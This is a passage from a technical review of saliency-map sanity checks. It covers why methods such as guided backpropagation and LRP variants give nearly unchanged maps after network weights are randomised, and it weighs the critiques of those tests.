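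Integrated gradients and gradient times input fall in between. For a test image of a junco, a small bird, both maps still show the bird's outline after several blocks have been randomised. The correlation without signs, SSIM and HOG all reflect this resemblance. But the correlation with signs drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, and on Inception v3 its curve for both methods coincides with the curve for the plain input gradient, so by that measure the three methods are equally sensitive. A linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$ shows how these findings can both hold. When its weights are random, its input gradient $w$ is white noise, while its integrated gradients from a black image, $w_ix_i$, form a noisy copy of the photograph.

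Software often displays saliency maps as absolute values, so viewers see the part of the map that survives randomisation but miss the changes in sign. Colouring positive scores red and negative scores blue would reveal those changes.

In one example from the paper, an Inception v4 network estimated children's bone age from X-rays. The guided backpropagation map of a hand X-ray looked practically the same after all the network's weights were randomised.

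The claim that the two guided methods do not change at all needs correcting. Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the maps of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were randomised. In their own experiments, guided backpropagation still gives the same map when the last layer of VGG-16 is random, so the finding holds, but only for the later layers. The bone-age maps call for some caution for the same reason, since the comparison is between a trained network and a wholly random one.

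The result for guided Grad-CAM is less certain. The method multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The Grad-CAM map does respond to randomisation, so the product should too, at least in its broad outlines. But a reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the guided Grad-CAM pictures looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation pictures beside them. In one case, a corner that was zero in the Grad-CAM map was not zero in the product. Of the two outright failures in the 2018 paper, only that of guided backpropagation has been clearly confirmed with other code.

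### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector highlights sharp changes of brightness in an image, without using training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found that some were strikingly similar. The maps that most resembled the edge detector's output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. When the researchers blacked out everything in the photographs except the edges and computed the maps again, those from the two guided methods looked much the same as before.

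They also analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a final step that adds up the whole feature map. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the input gradient is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

The value at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby responses are positive. In a patch of plain sky, usually either all nine are positive or none are, so every pixel there gets the same value, which is the sum of the filter's weights in the first case and zero in the second. At the edge of a roof, the pattern is different, so the value is too. The edge shows up in the map even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may hold for stacks of convolutional layers, but they don't prove it.

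Reviewers of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues questioned the comparison with an edge detector, with some justification. One objected that a one-layer convolutional network really is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly. Another wrote that the maps only somewhat resemble an edge detector's, and that the remaining differences might come from the model. Trained classifiers do use edges, so resemblance to an edge detector isn't enough to discredit a method. The randomisation test is needed to show that the map would have looked the same without the training.

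The comparison shows that a convincing saliency map is poor evidence of why a network gave its answer. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted, and knows that the network answered "junco", will readily assume the outline was the reason, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

Scoring maps by how well they fall on the object doesn't remove the problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared many methods on VGG16 by how far their maps concentrate on the labelled object. Guided backpropagation, computed at an early layer, scored 0.632, close to the 0.651 of the paper's best new method and above integrated gradients (0.554) and a random baseline (0.425). Yet guided backpropagation's maps on the same architecture do not depend on the layer that computes the class scores.

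### Tests from 2020 to 2026

The claim that many saliency methods fail randomisation tests rests mainly on later work. Sixt and colleagues examined eight methods that replace the ordinary gradient with a rule of their own on the way back through the network, and seven failed:

- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in the variants that treat positive and negative contributions separately.
- Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop, which pass back only positive contributions.
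- PatternAttribution, which estimates from data which part of a unit's input is signal and which is noise.
- DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which discard part of the signal on its way back. RectGrad sets the lowest 98 per cent of it to zero.

Of the eight methods, only DeepLIFT passed the randomisation test. LRP's basic rule, which Sixt and colleagues class with the gradient methods, is not among the seven that failed.

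They tested a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and two larger ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, using 200 validation images. They randomised the layers from last to first and measured the SSIM between each new map and the original. For the failing methods on VGG-16, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after they had randomised some convolutional layers. With some variants, randomising the last layer only reversed the sign of the whole map, so they also compared each new map with the negative of the original and kept the higher score.

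A companion test keeps the trained weights and compares the map for an image's correct class with the map for another class chosen at random. In VGG-16, the two class scores share every layer except the last, where each class has its own weights. For the methods that failed the randomisation test, the SSIM between the two maps was again very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, a common LRP variant gives practically the same map for "cat" as for "spaniel".

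Combining LRP rules gives an intermediate result. Some practitioners apply LRP's basic rule to the final fully connected layers and a variant that favours positive contributions to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16 the resulting maps do change under randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly whole regions get brighter or darker, while the fine detail within each region stays the same.

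*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) confirms that some LRP maps keep part of their structure. It ran the cascading test on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which is a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them through attention. After full randomisation, the LRP variant that weights positive and negative contributions separately kept a Spearman correlation of magnitude 0.454 with its original maps, the highest of all the methods compared, and a HOG correlation of 0.469. On the convolutional VGG-16, LRP with a small stabilising constant in its denominator kept 0.341 and 0.457 respectively. These figures are far above what would be expected from noise, but well below the near-identity that Sixt and colleagues found for similar rules, partly because they describe a fully random network and partly because the measures differ.

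The same paper also measures the change inside the network. It treats the backward pass as a large set of routes from the class score to the pixels, each with a probability, and uses the Hellinger distance to compare these probabilities in the trained and randomised networks. The distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. It jumps as soon as the first layer is randomised and stays near its level for fully random networks. Across images, it is almost unrelated to how similar the two maps look (rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value). An LRP map can therefore look much the same after randomisation even when it is computed through quite different routes.

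Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of method, SEAMS, in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. SEAMS searches for the smallest part of an image that keeps a chosen output of the network nearly unchanged when distorted or blurred content replaces the rest. Because its masks can resemble the output of an edge detector, they computed masks for 100 ImageNet images with a trained model, and again after randomising every parameter. The pixel-by-pixel correlation between the two masks averaged 0.278, and their overlap (the area both masks select divided by the area either selects) was only 0.042.

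Trędowicz and colleagues count this as a pass. In the same paper, repeated searches on the same trained network gave correlations above 0.8, while two different trained architectures, a transformer and a convolutional network, gave correlations between 0.27 and 0.33 and overlaps of about 0.12. By correlation, the trained model's mask is about as close to a random network's as one trained architecture's mask is to another's, and only the overlap separates the two cases. This comparison is rough because the experiments didn't necessarily use the same images and models. The check also randomised the whole network at once, so a method that depended on the early layers and ignored the last one could still pass.

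**LIME and KernelSHAP** use only the network's outputs, which they record while hiding parts of the image. Sixt and colleagues argue that such methods can't have the fault found in the modified backward passes, since they make no backward pass, though they may have other limitations. If random weights change the network's outputs, the scores of the hidden regions should change too, but the outlines of the regions need not. The version of KernelSHAP in *Playing the Network Backward* gives one score to each of 80 superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. If software finds these patches from the photograph alone, their borders will be the same for a random network, so the maps may score as somewhat similar on a measure that compares contours. These are predictions from how the two methods work, without randomisation figures to support them.

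### What a pass or a fail implies about location

We learn more when a map fails the randomisation test than when it passes. Only the last layer of VGG-16 has weights that are specific to a single class. If the map stays the same when those weights are randomised, it contains no evidence about them. In the husky and wolf experiment, everything the classifier learned from its 20 photographs was in the last layer. If guided backpropagation behaved on that classifier as it does on VGG-16, it would produce the same map before and after someone erased the rule about snow.

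That is enough to rule a method out as evidence about what a network has learned to distinguish. It doesn't make the map meaningless. The methods that Sixt and colleagues failed can still reflect the early layers, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map which ignores the weights may convey something about the architecture. (Researchers also dispute whether a high similarity score always means that a method is insensitive.)

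Passing the randomisation tests shows only that the weights affect the map somewhere. One reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues said, in substance, that the tests can identify bad explanations but can't really identify good ones. The input gradient passes, but it can't distinguish network A from network C. To test whether a method can locate knowledge, we would have to change the weights without changing the function, and the input gradient is bound to fail that test.

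In the one-layer-at-a-time test, a map may change when someone randomises layer 5 and leaves the rest of the network as it was. That change does not show that layer 5 holds the knowledge behind the decision.

Network A shows why this doesn't follow. Its first layer passes the two pixels on unchanged (for positive values), and an engineer could have wired it by hand without any training. Now replace that layer's weights with arbitrary numbers, so that $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)$. At $x=(2,1)$ both units are active, and the input gradient for class 1 changes from $(3,1)$ to

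$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&7\end{pmatrix}$$

The second pixel now scores higher than the first. The map has changed thoroughly, even though the layer contained no learned information. It changed because the signal has to pass through that layer.

If $h_{1a}$ and $h_2$ in network C receive these same new weights, the class 1 map again changes from $(3,1)$ to $(5,7)$, whatever happens to $h_{1b}$. But C, unlike A, stores part of the class 1 rule about $x_1$ in its first layer. So the test can give the same result whether or not a network stores the rule in that layer.

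In a deep network without shortcuts between layers, the input gradient is a product with one factor for each layer's weights, so randomising any layer will normally change the gradient and therefore the map. If a changed map showed that the randomised layer stored knowledge used in a decision, every layer would store knowledge for every decision. That may be true of some networks, but this test can't identify them because it gives the same result for all networks of this kind.

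How much the map changes when a layer is randomised depends on the random weights as well as on what the layer had learned, so it may not rank the layers reliably. In a residual network, very small random weights leave a block that passes its input on almost unchanged, while large ones add random output much larger than the input.

The cascading test randomises layers from the top down, and this order also affects the results. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed correlation is already near zero once the top layers are random, so randomising the remaining layers can hardly reduce it further. Someone who looked only at that curve might conclude that the network stores its knowledge in the top layers. A test that started from the bottom would first disturb the layer nearest the pixels.

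A map that stays the same when weights are randomised is an equally unreliable guide to location. Guided backpropagation produces the same map after the last layer of VGG-16 is randomised, even though the network needs that layer to produce its answers.

Randomising a whole layer is also far too coarse to show the owner of the snow classifier where the rule about snow is stored. It removes the rule along with whatever the layer contributed to recognising snowploughs and tabby cats. An edit that locates the rule has to leave that other recognition intact, and randomising the whole layer can't show that such an edit exists.

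The route-based measure in *Playing the Network Backward* covers the units themselves but has a similar limit. It compares routes unit by unit, so just reordering a layer's units could produce a large distance.

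## Why some saliency maps barely change

Guided backpropagation gives the same map before and after random numbers replace the last layer of VGG-16. This is a fault in the method, because the network can't tell one class from another without that layer. But a map can also stay the same after randomisation for reasons that have little to do with the method. The network may still process the image much as it did before. The maps for a trained network and a random one may be supposed to highlight the same pixels on that task. Or the similarity measure may give a high score to maps that differ.

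In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) conjectured that low-level features dominate the maps and that a network's architecture strongly shapes those features. Later explanations are more specific and differ between saliency methods.

### Guided backpropagation redraws part of the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a small network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. For one patch $y$ of the image, the guided backpropagation map for class $k$ is proportional to

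$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(V_{ik},0)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th filter and $V_{ik}$ is the weight from that filter's response at the patch to the class score. The full map adds up these sums, each at its own position in the image.

A filter enters the sum only if it responds positively to the patch. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond positively to $y$ all point within 90° of it, so their average points roughly along $y$. Suppose a patch has two pixels, $y=(2,1)$, and there are eight filters: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and their negatives. Only the first four respond positively, and their sum is $(3,1)$, which is nearly parallel to the patch (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99). The map therefore roughly reproduces the patch, even though the filters are untrained.

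The condition on $V_{ik}$ prevents the filters from cancelling. In the plain gradient, about half of the active filters have a minus sign. If the signs here were plus, minus, minus and plus, the total would be $(1,-3)$, which looks nothing like the patch. Choosing another class changes which filters drop out of the guided sum, but with many filters the average of the rest still points along $y$, so every class gets roughly the same saliency map.

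This works with a realistic number of filters when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that a good average needs at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours. In their tests on a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet produced only noise. All three methods produced noise from a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Each of those units takes in the whole photograph, about 150,000 numbers, whereas a 7 by 7 filter takes in 147. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller photograph, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

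DeconvNet also redraws the image if the network has max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest response in each small region. The largest response is usually positive, so sending the signal back through it has much the same effect as the condition DeconvNet leaves out.

In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced the photograph in every detail, while in the trained network it left out much of the background. When the trained weights were loaded up to a chosen layer and the later layers were left random, more of the background disappeared with each additional convolutional layer, up to the fifth and last group. Loading the fully connected layers as well, which matter most for the class, made almost no difference. So the map does depend on learned weights, but these are the weights that decide which patches get through the convolutional layers, whatever the class.

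Nie and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, whereas randomising a layer in the fifth group left it clean and without background. They conclude that earlier convolutional layers matter more for the guided backpropagation map. This does not imply that those layers also matter more for the network's decision.

Nie and colleagues' explanation of why trained networks give every class the same map has a weak step. They infer that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer send back almost the same picture because their incoming weights have similar histograms. But two lists of weights can have the same histogram with the weights in a completely different order. The measurements are better evidence. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, the maps for two randomly chosen classes were much closer together for guided backpropagation and DeconvNet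 than for the plain gradient. And when a tiny, deliberately chosen change to a photograph of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a "busby" (a fur hat), the gradient map changed markedly, while the other two stayed almost the same.

### Why positive relevance gives every class the same map

Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and one variant of LRP pass back only positive contributions. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives the following share of unit $j$'s relevance:

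$$Z^+_{ij}=\frac{\max(w_{ij}h_i,0)}{\sum_k\max(w_{kj}h_k,0)}$$

The map is the product $Z^+_1Z^+_2\cdots Z^+_n v$, where each $Z^+_i$ is the matrix of shares for one layer and $v$ selects the class. None of these matrices has a negative entry.

Suppose each layer has two units and each matrix is proportional to

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing by 3 gives the shares, two thirds and one third. The first column of the product is the map for class 1, and the second is the map for class 2.

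| Layers passed | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

A cosine of 1 means two maps differ only in overall brightness, which software removes when it rescales them for display. After ten layers the maps are (29525, 29524) and (29524, 29525), which no viewer could tell apart.

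Sixt and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1. It takes a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, and it excludes limits in which one column is zero or two columns are at right angles. The product then tends to a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector $c$:

$$\prod_{l=1}^{\infty}A_l=c\,\gamma^{T}$$

Multiplying $c\gamma^T$ by any starting vector $v$ gives $c$ times the number $\gamma\cdot v$. The choice of class can therefore change the map's brightness or reverse its sign, but not which pixels stand out.

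The proof tracks the widest angle between any two columns of the product. Multiplying by another matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of them. Each mixture lies between the columns it combines, so the widest angle can't grow, and it should shrink to zero as long as the mixing continues. The theorem's exclusions are necessary because some matrices, such as the identity, mix nothing. The identity's columns stay at right angles however many times it is multiplied by itself.

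There is a gap in the proof, which scales every column to length one without adjusting how much each column then contributes to the next mixture. Repeating the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

meets the theorem's conditions, yet the two columns of the product never come within 45 degrees of each other. This doesn't rescue the saliency methods. The columns of $Z^+$ consist of shares that add up to 1, and for such columns the conclusion holds, because each multiplication brings two columns closer by an amount that depends on how much they overlap.

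Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how far the convergence gets. They passed two random relevance vectors down from a high layer and took the cosine between the results, using 200 images and five random vectors per image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the methods that failed the randomisation test reached a cosine of at least 0.99. Even on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the variant of LRP that keeps only positive contributions had a median cosine above 0.999999. In a simulation that multiplied random non-negative matrices with half their entries set to zero, the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

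Convolution slows the convergence of the relevance vectors. A 1-by-1 filter never mixes positions, so they converge separately at each position, and the relative brightness of different regions can still change. With larger filters, neighbouring positions overlap and the whole map slowly converges. This is why, in the randomisation test, whole regions of the maps from combined LRP rules got brighter or darker but kept their fine detail.

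Negative relevance makes it possible to avoid convergence. If we change one sign in the example, to

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

the columns are at right angles and stay so after any number of multiplications. Negative entries don't guarantee this, however. With both off-diagonal entries negative, three layers give $(14,-13)$ for class 1 and $(-13,14)$ for class 2, which is nearly the same pattern with its sign reversed.

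DeepLIFT was the only modified backward pass that didn't converge, because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other at every layer while still keeping them separate. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. Their explanation is less complete for PatternAttribution, because they could show convergence only by measuring it on a single set of pattern matrices. The theorem doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose backward pass includes a ReLU and so isn't a product of matrices.

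### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input and integrated gradients produce maps that resemble the photograph because both formulas multiply by the pixel values, as in the example of the linear classifier with random weights. Neither method has that fault in the backward pass.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplier in integrated gradients by removing it, which leaves the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. They randomised an Inception network from the top down. From the third step on, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while those with it still showed the image. Removing the multiplier almost halved the SSIM with the original map. They used only about ten images, but the effect is large and expected from the formula.

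The effect nearly vanished in text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the same test on BERT, a language model, after training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. BERT represents each word as a long vector, so they added up the scores of the vector's entries to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled out in the sum. With or without the multiplier, the median similarity to the original explanation fell to about zero. So the formula alone doesn't make an explanation look unchanged. It does so for images because a viewer, or SSIM, can recognise a photograph's shapes beneath the noise.

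Whether the multiplier is a fault depends on what the map is for. Integrated gradients divides up the change in the score between the baseline and the image, so a pixel with the same value in both gets zero attribution, whatever the network's weights. For a digit on a black background, a digit-shaped map is therefore correct for both the trained network and the random one, but the visible digit is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at the map both with and without the multiplier.

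Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, propose a different remedy, which makes the classes compete for each pixel. They compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one. They keep a negative score only if no other class gives a lower one. In a random network, each class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or lowest score, so with 1,000 classes only about two pixels in a thousand should keep their scores. On VGG-19, randomising any one layer made the map almost blank, while the trained network's maps remained about as good as they were without the competition. The method doesn't help locate knowledge, because the map goes blank whichever layer is randomised.

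### What the network keeps after randomisation

These causes all lie in the methods' formulas. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2022) argues that even a faithful map should often stay partly the same, because randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact.

The network can be written as $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the upper part, whose weights are randomised. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some feature of the image, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it. For example, if the lower layers respond only to edges, the exact shade of a smooth lake has no effect on the class scores before or after randomisation, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark both times.

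Binder and colleagues illustrate this by randomising a VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, using five sets of random weights. The LRP maps still highlighted faces, the outline of a fish, a flagstick and a golf ball, but not the lake, the grass or bare skin. A map of the activations at layer 12, which does not depend on any later layer, showed a similar pattern.

The argument's logic is sound, but the illustration is less convincing. It uses LRP rules in the convolutional layers that give extra credit to positive weights, and such rules tend to produce the same map whatever the higher layers pass down. We therefore can't tell from the pictures how much of the similarity comes from the network and how much from the rules. The argument also shows only that what the lower layers ignore must stay dark. It doesn't determine which of the remaining features $g$ uses, and a faithful map should change across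 those features.

Skip connections, the paths by which the signal in a residual network bypasses a block's weights, preserve more. If the top of the network is roughly linear, the class score splits into two parts:

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

Here $\theta_R$ stands for the randomised weights, and $B$ is the part that bypasses them. Suppose a class score of 10 gets 8 from the bypass and 2 from the block containing those weights. If randomising the weights changes the 2 to −1, the score is still 7, and a good map should change little. Binder and colleagues found this pattern when they randomised a single convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34. The 1,000 class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed. When they split the map into its two paths, the part from the block had changed a great deal, but it was much weaker than the part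 from the bypass.

This is a good reason to distrust the one-layer-at-a-time test on residual networks. It is a weaker reason to distrust the cascading test, because that test starts by randomising the layer that computes the class scores, which no shortcut bypasses.

The third argument concerns strongly active regions, and it applies to any ReLU network. Take one unit just above the intact layers. Let $L$ be a set of strongly active inputs and $S$ a set of weakly active ones, with every input in $L$ at least $K$ times as active as every input in $S$. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Binder and colleagues' Theorem 2 concerns the chance that the weak inputs together contribute at least as much as the strong ones, and gives it as

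$$P=\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{K}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{|L|}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|L|$ are the numbers of inputs in each set. (This is the tail of a Cauchy distribution.) With equal numbers and $K=3$, the chance is about 10 per cent, and with $K=10$ about 3 per cent. If there are nine times as many weak inputs and $K=3$, it rises to 25 per cent.

The theorem states that $P$ is the exact probability that the strong inputs' total is positive and the weak inputs' total is at least as large. But the proof assumes that the strong total is positive and replaces the actual activations with their limiting values, so $P is an upper bound on a conditional probability. Correcting this slightly strengthens the case, because the strong total is positive only half the time, and the probability that both things happen is therefore at most $P/2$, or about 5 per cent in the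 first example.

For methods such as gradient times input, inputs that contribute more to a unit also get higher scores. Regions with strong activations should therefore usually stay bright after randomisation. Binder and colleagues prove this only for a single unit. Estimates from the activations of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 gave low probabilities that a weaker activation would score higher than a stronger one. But a deep stack of random layers contains very many units, and the only evidence that the effect carries through all of them is a set of examples.

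Tests on object detectors, which draw boxes around objects as well as naming them, also suggest that the network matters. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) compared several saliency methods on several detectors and concluded that the result depends more on the model than on the method. For example, when every weight was random, guided backpropagation combined with SmoothGrad produced pure noise on EfficientDet-D0, so it passed, but it failed on Faster R-CNN. A result from one architecture may therefore not hold for another.

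### When a trained and a random network should agree

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. A network trained to recognise digits should base its answer on the digit, but a network with random weights can also respond only to the digit, because the rest of the image is blank. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps from the two networks are therefore no evidence against the saliency method, and that ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem.

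They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the task, they would compare the maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \Pr(T=t\mid X=x)\,\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random network, and the probability weights each task by how likely it is to have supplied the image. The original test covers only ordinary tasks. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial ones, for which they know what a correct map should highlight.

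In the half-digit task, about half of the MNIST pictures had half of the digit deleted (the bottom half according to the paper's text, the top half according to a caption), and a network was trained to classify pictures as complete or incomplete. On a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map was clearly different from a random network's.

The two-object task added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name what was added, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's.

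The paired-image task used small ImageNet photographs from ten classes, divided into two groups. Each picture combined a photograph from the first group, such as an espresso, with one from the second, such as a baboon, and the correct label was always the class of the first photograph. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 was about 77 per cent accurate, and its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. The maps of a ResNet-18 with random weights and of one without the further training highlighted both halves.

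These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights. They agree with the finding of Nie and colleagues that trained convolutional layers filter out parts of the image. In the paired-image task a baboon never decides the label, so further training can teach the convolutional layers to suppress baboons, and the map will reflect that. But the experiments don't test the last layer on its own. A network that has to recognise both cats and spaniels can't filter out either animal early on, and in that case the positive rules gave the same map for both classes. To answer that objection, Yona and Greenfeld would have had to keep the trained convolutional layers and randomise only the layer above them. They also judged the maps by eye, from a few examples.

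### Noise, signs and black pixels

The similarity measures can also give noise a good score. SSIM contains the covariance of the two maps within each window, which is about zero if one map is noise. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with fixed means and no negative covariance, the expected size of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. If two maps have the same mean and a variance of 1 in some window, and the small constants in SSIM are negligible, a covariance of 0.6 gives an SSIM of about 0.6, while noise gives about 0. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get close to the best possible score. The same holds for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between two maps.

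This matters because gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain the input gradient's good score. Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation scores with results from an occlusion test, in which they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the class probability fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking was almost the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

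Blurring the object in a photograph usually lowers the score for its class, so a method that outlines the object can do well on the occlusion test without using the weights that distinguish one class from another, at least on photographs with a single object. Binder and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses of the test, including that the blurred images are partly implausible and that a different way of changing them would give different results. So we can't tell from the disagreement between the tests which one to believe.

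The plain gradient is always the same for a given network and image, so if the map changes after randomisation, the change in the weights must have caused it, however noisy the map looks. But noise makes the size of the change hard to interpret, because a very small change in the weights might have altered the map just as much. Running a method twice on the trained network would show whether it was just producing random numbers.

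Attribution signs and black pixels shift the scores in the opposite direction. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which had reported rank correlations near 1 between integrated gradients maps of trained and random networks on MNIST. Sundararajan and Taly had proposed integrated gradients with a third author, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their argument is easy to check.

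Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in an MNIST picture are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. Two lists with zeros in the same half of their positions and random positive numbers elsewhere have a rank correlation above 0.8. If they share zeros in 80 per cent of their positions, the correlation is about 0.98. The reported correlation therefore came largely from the black background.

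Sundararajan and Taly repeated the measurement on 50 pictures. When they left out the black pixels but still used absolute values, the correlation fell sharply once the output layer was random, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to multiplying by the image, since two maps each made by multiplying the image by a random vector have an average correlation of 0.424 on the same measure. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

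The pictures also lost information about the size of the scores. As the network became random, the sum of the scores in each map (which equals the change in the class score from the baseline) shrank towards zero. Viewers couldn't see this because the software had stretched every map to the same range of brightness.

The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations both with and without signs, which partly answers this criticism. Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method on one dataset, and they say they haven't shown saliency methods to be trustworthy.

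### Using the test as a yes-or-no check

The critics dispute what a high similarity score means, but they accept the principle behind the test. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should use a method for debugging if its maps don't depend on the model. But they think this requirement may be too weak to help choose between methods, since the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both meet it on their tasks. Binder and colleagues also accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They would keep the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has an effect, but would not use it to rank methods that pass.

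Used this way, the test still counts against guided backpropagation and the purely positive rules. We should expect some similarity after the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized, because the lower layers are intact and strong activations remain. But that doesn't explain why the positive rules give practically the same map for a cat and a spaniel in one photograph, even with all the trained weights intact. The evidence against integrated gradients is much weaker, because most of the similarity comes from the multiplier, the missing signs and the black pixels.

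Binder and colleagues suggest two ways to make the scores fairer. An experimenter could compare the maps only where the intact layers respond to the image, or first subtract the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They concede that both are hard to define in general and would have to suit each architecture.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two new versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing two maps, so it avoids SSIM and rank correlations. They report that both versions are more reliable than the original.

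Guided backpropagation might do well on Efficient MPRT. Its maps leave out the background for a trained VGG-16 but show every detail for one with random weights, so they should become more complex after randomisation, even though the trained network's map doesn't depend on the last layer. Because Efficient MPRT randomises all the weights together, it also can't show which layers a map depends on.

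The original version is also still in use. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran it with Quantus, a software package that can randomise a network from the top down, from the bottom up, or one layer at a time, and scored the maps by rank correlation. Randomising from the bottom up addresses one of Binder and colleagues' objections, because it disturbs the strongly active features first instead of last.

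## Scoring weights instead of pixels

Taking the derivative of a class score with respect to the network's weights, instead of the image's pixels, gives a gradient for each weight. These gradients can distinguish networks whose saliency maps are identical. But a gradient only measures how much the output would change if the weight changed slightly, and a weight that holds none of the relevant knowledge can still have a large gradient.

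### Two derivatives from one backward pass

Before its ReLU, unit $i$ of layer $l$ computes

$$z^l_i=\sum_j W^l_{ij}\,h^{l-1}_j+b^l_i$$

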